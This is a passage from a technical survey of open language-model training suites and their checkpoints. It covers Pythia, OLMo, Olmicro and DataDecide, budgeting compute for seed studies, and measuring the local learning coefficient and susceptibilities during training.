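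The timing result is less precise than the correlations suggest. Trott used few checkpoints after step 1,000 and none at step 2,000, so seeds whose timing differed by a thousand steps or more could look alike. Trott also identified the heads by where they direct attention and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

One objection is that researchers can't run such tests on most models, which have no public seeds or checkpoints. Trott replies that a question does not become less important because it is hard to answer, and that researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2. Some tests also don't need checkpoints. Comparing where a mechanism is located, for example, requires only several finished models. Trott concedes that closing the gap would probably take coordination between many institutions.

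The reply is convincing for small models. Trott ran the whole analysis on a 2022 Mac laptop, using runs that had taken more than 36,000 A100-hours to train. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, likewise began with one run each at 14 and 410 million parameters, then added a check on nine 14-million-parameter seeds at all 154 checkpoints. The objection still holds for mechanisms that only larger models have, because checking a circuit in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model against a second seed would require training another model of that size.

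### Spending 72,300 A100-hours

The best division of a budget depends on the smallest model that shows the effect being studied. For the divergence between seeds, 160 million parameters may be enough, and the public runs may already answer the question without new training. Pythia's term-frequency effect shows up only in the larger models, so seventy runs at 160 million parameters would not show when it develops.

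The budget is enough for five full runs at 2.8 billion parameters, but the runs can stop early. In the original run, the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers passes 25 points somewhere between steps 13,000 and 39,000, and the change the Pythia team reported came after step 65,000. A run that stops at step 90,000 covers both and takes 8,960 A100-hours instead of 14,240. It also ends before the deduplicated data begins to repeat. The new runs must still follow the learning-rate schedule of the full 143,000-step run.

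| Item | A100-hours | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication test on the public 2.8-billion run | 2 | $3 |
| Seven new runs to step 90,000 | 62,700 | $102,900 |
| The same test on the new checkpoints | 11 | $18 |
| One replacement if a run fails | 8,960 | $14,700 |
| Left over | about 600 | $1,000 |

The first item should be done first because it could change the plan. Each group of numbers has 500 prompts, so chance can move the measured gap by about 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. If the gap in the original run stays near 25 points for 10,000 steps, the team needs a different threshold, or it will mistake that noise for a difference between seeds.

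The seven new runs and the public run can also separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the text, if the eight runs combine two sets of initial weights with four data orders. If a particular stretch of text triggers the change, the two runs with the same order should pass 25 points at about the same step, and runs with different orders should not. If the text makes no difference, two runs with the same order will pass 25 points no closer together than runs with different orders.

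Sharing data orders between runs can make the estimates less precise. Eight unrelated runs would give the spread in timing to within about 27%. If the data order fully determines the results, eight runs that share four data orders amount to only four samples, and the error rises to 41%. Eight unrelated runs would also have an 83% chance of including at least one case of an outcome that occurs in a fifth of runs, such as the effect never appearing, but only a 34% chance for one that occurs in a twentieth.

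Branching the new runs from the original at, say, step 10,000 would take less compute. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that share more of their training disagree less, so branches would probably understate how much separate runs differ.

The eight smaller runs don't measure the spread in timing at 12 billion parameters, but the single public run at that size can serve as a check because its gap also passes 25 points somewhere between steps 13,000 and 39,000. Testing the 25 public checkpoints between those steps would take about two A100-hours and show whether the larger model's timing falls within the range of the smaller runs.

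## OLMo and other recent releases: longer runs, larger models, open post-training

Pythia's models are too weak for research on many newer abilities. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of a newer suite, reports that even the largest Pythia model scores below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and does no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions. To study such abilities, researchers need longer runs of larger models, with checkpoints from pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) and from the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chat or reasoning model. The main source of such runs is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle.

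### From OLMo to Olmo 3

Ai2 released the first OLMo in February 2024, and Ai2's *release notes* list two updates that year. The April version has 7 billion parameters and scores 52 on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25.

OLMo 2 has models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the 7 and 13 billion parameter models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the largest on up to 6 trillion, twenty times Pythia's 300 billion. The models train first on mostly web text, then for a shorter stage, often called mid-training, on selected high-quality text. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from both stages, at least one every 1,000 steps.

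Olmo 3 (Ai2 dropped the capitals) followed in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release as covering "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" behind the models. According to Ai2's announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from the initial weights to step 1,413,814. It also used 12 from mid-training and 9 from a third stage, which extends the length of text the model can handle. Dividing the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens by 1,413,814 steps gives about 4.2 million tokens a step, twice as many as Pythia.

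In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) also released Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones similar to those in Mamba and RWKV. Ai2 trained it on 6 trillion tokens, and it has intermediate checkpoints too.

The later stages of training, called post-training, usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program or another model scores highly. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a public model after each of these stages for all four sizes of OLMo 2 and both sizes of Olmo 3. With one model per stage, a researcher can tell which stage changed a behaviour, but not when during that stage. For the last stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 also released six intermediate checkpoints, 60 steps apart.

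Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes three versions trained from the same base model: Think for reasoning, Instruct for chat, and RL Zero, which follows a separate reinforcement-learning path. Researchers can therefore compare how different kinds of post-training change that base model.

### What these runs cost

Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, according to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. Those 1.38 million H100-hours would cost $2.75 million at the summary's price of $2 an hour, or $4.3 million at the 2026 rate of $3.10. The run took 19 times as many GPU-hours as the largest Pythia model, on chips about three times as fast.

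Post-training can also take a lot of compute. After the first release, Ai2 continued the Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This took 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire training run of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose by over 20 points.

Final runs use a small part of the compute needed to develop a model like this. The newsletter item *a full accounting of models gpu use* attributes 82.2% of the Olmo 3 project's training GPU-hours to experiments and 17.8% to the final runs, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Anyone who repeats a published recipe with a new seed does not need to repeat those experiments.

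### Olmicro: Pythia's design with newer models

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a suite meant to do for current models what Pythia did for those of 2023. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Four fifths of the layers are recurrent and the rest use attention.

The table gives the technical report's estimated training time for all three stages, as summarized by PyTorchKR. The report assumes that the processors reach half their rated speed. The B300 is newer than the B200, so using the B200's price of $6.94 an hour probably underestimates the cost.

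| Parameters | Training tokens | B300-hours | Cost at the B200 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 623 billion | 190 | $1,300 |
| 450 million | 954 billion | 540 | $3,700 |
| 810 million | 1.62 trillion | 1,690 | $11,700 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.79 trillion | 5,380 | $37,300 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.27 trillion | 19,780 | $137,200 |

Ai2 trained one seed per size. Nine more seeds of the smallest model would cost about $12,000. That is less than nine more seeds of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model would cost, even though each run would use twice as many tokens.

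Every Pythia model trains on the same number of tokens, but Olmicro pretrains each model on 2,000 tokens per parameter (not counting parameters in the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers). The largest model therefore pretrains on twelve times as much text as the smallest. If an ability appears only in the larger models, the cause could be their size or the extra text. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts helps, but the smallest model's learning rate reaches zero before the largest is a tenth of the way through pretraining.

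Branching is easier in Olmicro because each training stage starts with a new optimizer. The learning rate falls to zero at the end of a stage, and the next stage loads only the weights, whereas in Olmo 3 the optimizer state carries over. A researcher can likewise start a new mid-training run from any Olmicro pretraining checkpoint by loading only its weights. For exact branches within a stage, Ai2's *Olmicro* collection on Hugging Face includes the full training state.

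Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark averages of the four smaller models, and it predicted the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average to within 0.3 points. This is only one prediction, and training any of the five models with another seed might have changed the error. Ai2 also applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the suite, and the largest model reached 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. PyTorchKR notes that the release contains only the base models, so researchers who want to study that improvement step by step have to do the post-training themselves.

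### Shrinking weights and growing outliers

Large training runs sometimes become unstable, meaning the loss rises suddenly or creeps upward when it should be falling. Ai2 had this problem with the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) looked for possible causes by measuring the magnitudes of the model's weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers) at successive checkpoints.

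Earlier work had found that the weights of T5, a Google model, kept growing during pretraining even as the loss levelled off. To check this in OLMo, Merrill took all *n* weights θ outside the embedding table and computed two averages:

mean size = (1/*n*) Σ |θᵢ|  and  root-mean-square size = √((1/*n*) Σ θᵢ²)

Both fell steadily through the run, the opposite of the T5 result. Merrill lists several differences that could explain this, including the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the model size and the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. One run of each model isn't enough to separate these explanations, but training small models with different settings could help do so.

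An average can fall while a few weights grow, so Merrill also used two measures of outliers:

max-sparsity = largest |θᵢ| ÷ median |θᵢ|

norm-sparsity = root-mean-square size ÷ mean size

Norm-sparsity equals 1 if all weights have the same size, and about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution. Outliers push it up because it squares the weights, which gives large ones more influence. Max-sparsity rose during training, while norm-sparsity fell at first and then rose after step 40,000. A rise in max-sparsity alone would be weak evidence that outliers grow, because it also rises when the largest weight stays the same and the typical weight shrinks.

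Activations give more direct evidence. Merrill ran 500 documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, through every checkpoint studied and recorded the activations at each layer. Typical activations shrank, most of all in the early layers. But a histogram for the embedding layer shows ten activations larger than any at initialization. Beyond layer 12, each layer has at most one such activation.

Both trends could make training unstable. OLMo normalizes activations before each layer by dividing them by their overall size. The gradient that passes back through this division is proportional to 1/‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the activation vector *x*. Halving the activations therefore doubles the gradient, and large gradients can destabilize the run. Outliers are a problem because low-precision arithmetic loses accuracy when very large and very small numbers appear together.

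Merrill presents this as a possible explanation of OLMo's instability. Checkpoints from one run cannot show that small embeddings caused it; that would require a second run in which the embeddings stay large. Ai2 stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings in OLMo 2, but it also changed the initial weights and the placement of the normalization, so comparing the two generations does not isolate the effect of removing weight decay.

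The measurements took very little compute. The documents contain at most about a million tokens, so a forward pass over all of them takes about three minutes on an A100 at the efficiency of the Pythia runs, which costs 8 cents per checkpoint. Computing the weight statistics requires no text.

### DataDecide: 25 datasets, three seeds

Successive OLMo releases differ in data, architecture and training settings, whereas Ai2's *DataDecide* (2025) keeps the recipe fixed and changes the data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. They released more than 30,000 checkpoints from these 1,050 runs. A full run used about 100 tokens per parameter, but to save compute, the team stopped the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through at every size below 1 billion parameters.

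Developers often test datasets on small models, then train a large model on the best one. To measure how often this works, the team compared datasets in pairs, as Heineman and colleagues did, using 300 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter target model. The dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run because it uses both a smaller model and fewer tokens.

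The team also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it to the large one. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. Switching to continuous scores, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, helped more. With these scores, the smallest experiments predicted the better dataset over 80% of the time on benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the large model's compute.

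An 80% success rate still means about 60 wrong decisions in 300, though most of these are probably between datasets that perform almost equally well. The large model here has only 1 billion parameters, so the result covers a much smaller increase in size than developers usually make.

DataDecide is also useful for questions about timing, although the team did not design it for them. At 1 billion parameters, it has 75 complete runs that differ in dataset, seed or both. If an ability appears at similar steps in all three seeds on one dataset, but earlier or later on another dataset, the data probably affects its timing. Repeating those 75 runs would take 80,000 to 160,000 A100-hours, or $131,000 to $263,000, by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula.

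### How the suites compare

Several other groups publish checkpoints. LLM360, a project for fully open language models, released Amber, with 7 billion parameters, in 2023 and later K2, with 65 billion. Swiss universities developed Apertus, which comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ettin, from Johns Hopkins University, pairs models that predict the next word with models that fill in hidden words, both trained on the same data.

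| Suite | Largest model | Its training tokens | Public checkpoints | Seeds per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model, 11 of them by step 512, then every 2.1 billion tokens | 10 up to 410M, 1 above |
| Amber (LLM360) | 7B | 1.3 trillion | 360, about every 3.5 billion tokens | 1 |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 6 trillion | At least every 1,000 steps | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early training | 1B | 76 billion | 37, every 2.1 billion tokens | 1 |
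| DataDecide | 1B | 100 billion | Over 30,000 in 1,050 runs | 3 |
| Ettin | 1B | 2 trillion | Over 200, every 8 to 9 billion tokens | 1 |
| Apertus | 70B | 15 trillion | From pretraining | 1 |
| Olmo 3 | 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion | From every stage, every 4.2 billion tokens at 7B | 1 |
| Olmicro | 2.7B | 5.3 trillion | 1,707 in five models, mostly every 1,000 steps | 1 |

The newer suites cover much longer runs than Pythia, but most have fewer checkpoints from the beginning of training. To study phrases such as "let alone", Scivetti and colleagues chose 19 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, spaced closely at the start of training and widely at the end. The newer Ettin suite has no such early checkpoints, so they used its first 50. Pythia has at least 14 checkpoints by the point in training where Ettin has its first after initialization.

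In Pythia's small models, the seeds first converge and then diverge within the first 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model has checkpoints at steps 0 and 1,000, which are also 4.2 billion tokens apart, so similar changes could fall entirely between them. The 32-billion-parameter model uses larger steps. Each covers 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, one sequence per GPU (Wolfe, *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*), so a thousand steps cover 8.4 billion tokens.

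The gap matters less if changes come later in longer runs. He et al. found that the readout of OLMo-2-7B, like Pythia's, changes most within the first few percent of training. One percent of that run is about 9,000 steps, enough for several checkpoints. Some early changes probably depend on the number of tokens and others on the share of the run completed, and the learning-rate warmup may affect both.

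Ai2 has partly filled the gap for its 1-billion-parameter model with a separate release, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Its checkpoints are spaced as far apart as Pythia's are after step 1,000, so they are just as sparse around the point where induction heads form. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used all 37 of them, plus 20 from Olmo 3 7B, to study when classifiers can read linguistic information from a model. The experiments took about six hours on an Apple graphics chip.

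Researchers can recreate missing early checkpoints at little cost if the initial weights, the data and the code are public. Repeating the first 1,000 steps of Olmo 3 7B would take 100 to 200 H100-hours, or about $300 to $600, and researchers could save as many checkpoints as they wanted. They wouldn't need saved optimizer states, because Adam's averages are zero at the start of any run. They could compare the repeat with the public checkpoint at step 1,000 to see whether it had followed the original run.

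Branches that start later in training need the optimizer state, which is public for Olmicro, OLMo 2 and Pythia's 1.0-billion-parameter model. Amber, Ettin and the OLMo models also come with the order of their training data.

Adding seeds is much harder than adding early checkpoints. Repeating only the first stage of Olmo 3 7B would take roughly 140,000 to 280,000 H100-hours, or $430,000 to $870,000. A Google team repeated both pretraining and mid-training on Google's TPU chips to test its training software (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). The new run matched the original's loss curve and its results on held-out measurements. This is good evidence that the recipe gives the same overall result on different hardware, but weaker evidence about when abilities appear during training, since PolyPythias runs with nearly the same benchmark averages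 still gave different answers to many questions. Testing both sets of intermediate checkpoints on the same abilities would check this timing better.

Until large models have more seeds, researchers can at least test a finding in a second suite. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of independent directions in which a model's internal state varies around a piece of text, and tried to predict that number from the text's grammar and other linguistic features. In the middle layers, those features explained 51% of the variation in Pythia-6.9B and 44% in Apertus-8B. Agreement between models with different data and designs suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to one run. But when two suites disagree, any difference between them could be the cause, including the seed.

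### The distance from frontier models

Apertus 70B used the most training compute of the models in the table, about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. Olmo 3 32B used about 1 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The largest open suites therefore used between a twentieth and a third of GPT-4's compute, and companies have released far more capable models since. *Olmo 3* compares its reasoning model with open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B, and describes the gap as narrowing.

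Better data and methods let Olmo 3 do many things that GPT-4 could not, so compute alone overstates the difference in ability. But the strongest current models have abilities that no model with public checkpoints has, such as working reliably for many hours on a software project. So researchers can't tell whether those abilities appear suddenly or gradually, or whether pretraining or reinforcement learning produces them.

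The suites in the table also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and which many developers now prefer at large sizes. In 2024, Ai2 released OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active at a time. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes software that can train such models into the trillion-parameter range. Ai2 is using the software for its next generation of Olmo. Checkpoints from a run of that size would let outsiders study a much larger model, but repeating the run with different seeds would be even harder to afford than for Olmo 3 Think 32B, where ten runs would cost about $43 million.

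## The local learning coefficient measured along a training run

Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes thousands of gradient steps at every checkpoint, while benchmark tests need only forward passes. For a small model, estimating the LLC throughout a training run can take many times the compute used to train the model. The method is still attractive because a curve of the LLC over training might reveal a change that nobody has thought to test for. A multiplication test, for example, can only show when the model's multiplication changed.

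### How the coefficient counts constraints

Suppose training has reached weights *w*\* at the bottom of a valley in the loss *L*. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of *L*(*w*\*), and call their volume *V*(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe showed that it does so in a regular way:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that matters much less than the exponent λ, which is the LLC.

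The two-weight loss *L* = *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴, which has its minimum at zero, shows how the exponent arises. The loss stays below ε only if *w*₁ is at most about ε^(1/2) in size and *w*₂ at most about ε^(1/4). The area of allowed settings is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), so the LLC is 3/4. If ε falls to a sixteenth of its value, the range of *w*₁ falls to a quarter, the range of *w*₂ to a half and the area to an eighth. Adding a third weight with no effect on the loss would not change the LLC.

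If the loss rises quadratically in all *d* directions, the LLC is *d*/2, half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is lower, because some directions leave the loss almost unchanged. The steepness of the rise doesn't affect the exponent. Replacing *w*₁² with 100*w*₁² makes the allowed range of *w*₁ ten times narrower at every tolerance, but as the tolerance falls, the range still shrinks at the same rate.

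In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) also express the coefficient in bits. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying a parameter setting within it takes λ more bits. They estimated the LLC of ResNet-18, an image classifier, under different training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Most of the runs reached a training loss close to zero, so the resulting models differed little in training loss.

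### Sampling the weights near a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weight settings near the checkpoint and see how much worse they are:

LLC estimate = *nβ* × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature. Their product controls how strongly the samples concentrate around settings with low loss. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/(2*nβ*) to the average loss of the samples, however steep the valley is, because samples stay closer to the bottom of a steeper valley. Multiplying by *nβ* gives 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power gives 1/4, so the estimate for the two-weight example is again 3/4.

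The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

*w* ← *w* − (η/2) [*nβ* ∇*L*ₘ(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √η ξ

The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards lower loss, using the gradient of the loss on a small batch. The second pulls them back towards the checkpoint with strength γ, called the localization. The last term adds fresh random noise ξ to every weight, and η is the step size.

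A sequence of such steps is called a chain. Researchers usually run several chains from the same checkpoint, each with different noise, and average the results. They may discard the first steps of each chain because those are still close to the starting point. A step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Its forward pass already gives the loss on the batch, so Lau and colleagues reuse that loss in the average.

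The settings need calibration because a chain can fail in three ways, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If the step size is too small, the chain ends before the estimate has settled. If localization is weak, the chain can move to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

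They recommend trying a grid of settings on the final checkpoint and then testing the best ones on earlier checkpoints, where chains are often less stable. They also use the same sequence of noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve by removing some random variation between neighbouring points. This doesn't correct an error that all the points share.

The absolute value of an estimate depends heavily on these choices. The theory suggests setting *nβ* to *n*/log *n*, which is about 324,000 for the 5 million training sequences that Hoogland and colleagues used. They found sampling at such a low temperature impractical, so they replaced *n* with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. Estimates from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

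### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3.4 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, or 5,000 in all, and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. At four bytes per weight, all 5,000 checkpoints would take up only about 67 GB.

They smoothed the LLC curve and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages, and they then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each one.

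| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the preceding token, and the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
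| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The team found no clear change |

The first four stages also appeared in all five seeds the team trained. LM5 split into two or three parts in some seeds, but the team drew no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. The repeated runs make it unlikely that the early boundaries are accidents of one seed. The runs are weaker evidence that the LLC boundaries mark the most important moments, because the team searched for changes after finding the boundaries, and other tests might have matched other steps. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing.

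A second model also suggests that the LLC curve contains information that the loss curve does not. This 51,717-parameter transformer learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its estimated LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while its performance on typical inputs kept improving, so the LLC did not simply rise as the loss fell. Over the same period, many weights in its normalization layers shrank towards zero, which would leave other weights free to vary. Standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries between stages in this model.

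If Pythia went through the language model's stages after the same number of tokens, they would be hard to see in its public checkpoints. LM3 would run from step 317 to step 415, and Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512. Larger models may develop on a different schedule, but the comparison shows why Hoogland and colleagues saved so many checkpoints.

### More compute to measure than to train

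For the main language model, the team ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, using batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 A100-hours, compared with 6 for training the model. At the 2026 rate, the measurement cost about $328 and the training run $10.

The rule for measurement costs given earlier explains most of the difference. The tokens processed at each checkpoint are

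*S* = chains × steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

which comes to 410 million. At 500 checkpoints, that makes 205 billion tokens, or 40 times the training text. The reported hours give a ratio of about 33.

The team used fewer chains for the extra seeds. Measurement then took about 2 TPU-hours per run and training about 1.5. Going from 20 chains to one would cut measurement compute by only a factor of 20, which doesn't quite explain the drop from 33 times the training compute to 1.3 times, so other differences probably contributed. These estimates still showed the same four early stages. Much of the 200 hours was probably unnecessary for locating those stages, although the additional chains would matter more for measuring small differences between checkpoints.

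### A budget for Pythia-1B

The ratio is much better for a model trained on more text. Suppose a team runs four chains of 1,000 steps at each of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia's 1.0-billion-parameter model, with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. Training took 4,830 A100-hours. The table assumes that the sampler processes tokens as efficiently as the training program did.

| Measurement | Tokens processed | Share of training compute | A100-hours | Cost at 2026 rate |
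|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one checkpoint | 131 million | 0.04% | 2.1 | $3.50 |
| Whole model, all checkpoints | 20.2 billion | 6.7% | 325 | $530 |
| Calibration, 144 full-length estimates | 18.9 billion | 6.3% | 304 | $500 |
| Each of 144 components, all checkpoints | 2.9 trillion | 970% | 46,800 | $76,800 |

The calibration row covers four step sizes, four localization strengths and three temperatures, each tested at three checkpoints. Running this sweep with full-length chains would nearly double the compute needed for the whole-model curve. Shorter chains can rule out settings that make the chain diverge, but they can't show whether an estimate would have settled by step 1,000.

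The components in the last row are the model's 128 attention heads and its 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately between attention layers. Each component needs its own chains, because measuring it means letting its weights vary while all the others stay fixed. The figure of nearly ten training runs assumes that the sampler computes gradients for every weight. Skipping the gradients of the fixed weights and stopping the backward pass at the component's layer would reduce the compute by about half on average, to close to five training runs.

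The easiest way to save compute is to measure fewer checkpoints. Using forty, spaced closely early in training and widely later, would reduce the compute for the whole-model curve to about 1.7% of the training compute. The team could then add checkpoints around any apparent boundary.

Public runs save the most compute in comparisons between seeds. Measuring all ten of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs at every checkpoint would take about 1,700 A100-hours, or $2,800, whereas training the nine extra runs took nearly 23,000 A100-hours. Such a study could test whether the agreement Hoogland and colleagues found between five very small models also holds at this size, where training runs sometimes fail.

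### Larger models

Urdshals and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how well the models perform after compression, for example when their weights are stored with fewer bits. The bit interpretation of the LLC suggests that a model with a lower coefficient should tolerate coarser weights. They found that the LLC and compressibility were closely related, which is a useful check on the estimates because compression doesn't depend on SGLD.

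With the chains described above, one estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 15 A100-hours and cost $24. A full series of 154 estimates would take about 2,250 A100-hours and cost $3,700. That is 6.7% of the compute used in the training run, the same share as for the smaller model.

### Susceptibilities

A single LLC for the whole model can show that something has changed but not where. Susceptibilities give more detail by relating parts of the model to particular pieces of text. The term comes from physics, where it means how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the training data.

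Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the susceptibility of a component *C* to a token *y* after a text *x* as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − *L*)

The covariance is over samples near the checkpoint. In each sample, φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only the weights in *C* have moved, ℓ_xy is the loss on the chosen token, and *L* is the average loss. The value measures how giving that token slightly more weight in the data would change how much the component's weights can vary without harming the model. Estimating it requires only samples from an existing model, so it needs no retraining. Bayesian influence functions use the same kind of sampling to estimate the influence of individual training examples.

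The extra detail takes a lot of compute. Each sample requires computing the loss on every token of interest, and each component needs its own samples. Wang and Murfet computed the loss on a large fraction of the training text of the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. A forward pass over all the training text takes a third of the training run's compute. If they used half of the text, six samples for a single head would take as much compute as training the model, and the model has 16 heads.

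This ratio improves for larger models because the text to be scored does not have to grow with the training data. Half of the small model's training text is about 2.6 billion tokens. Scoring that much text once with Pythia-1B takes about 0.3% of its training compute, so about 350 samples would match the training run, compared with six for the small model. But the larger model has more components, which offsets part of this improvement.

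Even so, these studies can need a lot of hardware. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used 16 to 40 H200s to study groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. These would cost $50 to $124 an hour at the H100 rate of $3.10, which is probably too low for an H200. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the groups that Gordon and colleagues found in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This is some evidence that the samples reflect real structure, since sparse autoencoders analyse a model's activations without perturbing its weights.

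### Testing a susceptibility by retraining

Small models allow a more direct test. Wang and Murfet arranged the susceptibilities of the 16 heads in a table, with one column per token, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second pattern picked out tokens that an induction head helps to predict because they repeat an earlier sequence, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. The team then retrained the model with different weightings of those tokens, using four seeds for each.

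Induction heads hardly formed when the tokens had no weight in the loss, and formed sooner when the tokens had two or four times the normal weight. Models with normal weighting typically had one induction head and occasionally two, while those with four times the weight often had three. At about 6 A100-hours per model, the 16 runs would cost about $157.

The result supports using the susceptibilities as a guide to training data, but the test isn't very demanding, because anyone who knows how induction heads work would expect them to depend on repeated sequences. A comparison with tokens chosen by a simple search for repetition would show how much the sampling added.

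A second experiment tested singular learning theory's prediction that if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is more likely. The prediction applies if ordinary training behaves like the idealized statistical learning the theory describes. The team trained small transformers to decide whether parentheses were correctly nested, on data that also fit a simpler rule of accepting any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. With some seeds the models learned the nesting rule, and with others they learned the counting rule.

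Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training sequences that should raise the LLC of the nesting solution, then added more like them. The measured LLC rose, and all 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule. They scored 0.4% on average on sequences where the two rules disagree, compared with 31% for models trained on the original data.

In the attempt to favour the nesting rule, the added sequences were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell more. The average score still rose to 50%, in line with the change in the difference between the two LLCs. So the LLC predicted the direction of the shift in both cases, but the susceptibilities did not reliably predict how the LLC would respond. The team suggests that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method based on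 very small changes.

### Can the sampler be trusted?

In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once localization was strong enough, but they describe why this happens as an open problem. A stable curve can still be useful for finding changes, even if its values are not the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

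It is also hard to find one step size that suits every weight. A step large enough to move the chain along flat directions can make it unstable along steep ones. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared several samplers and got the most accurate results from SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning. Like Adam, RMSProp tracks each weight's squared gradients, so the sampler takes smaller steps where gradients are large. This requires storing one more number per weight but no extra gradient computations, and it may save compute by reducing the number of chains that fail.

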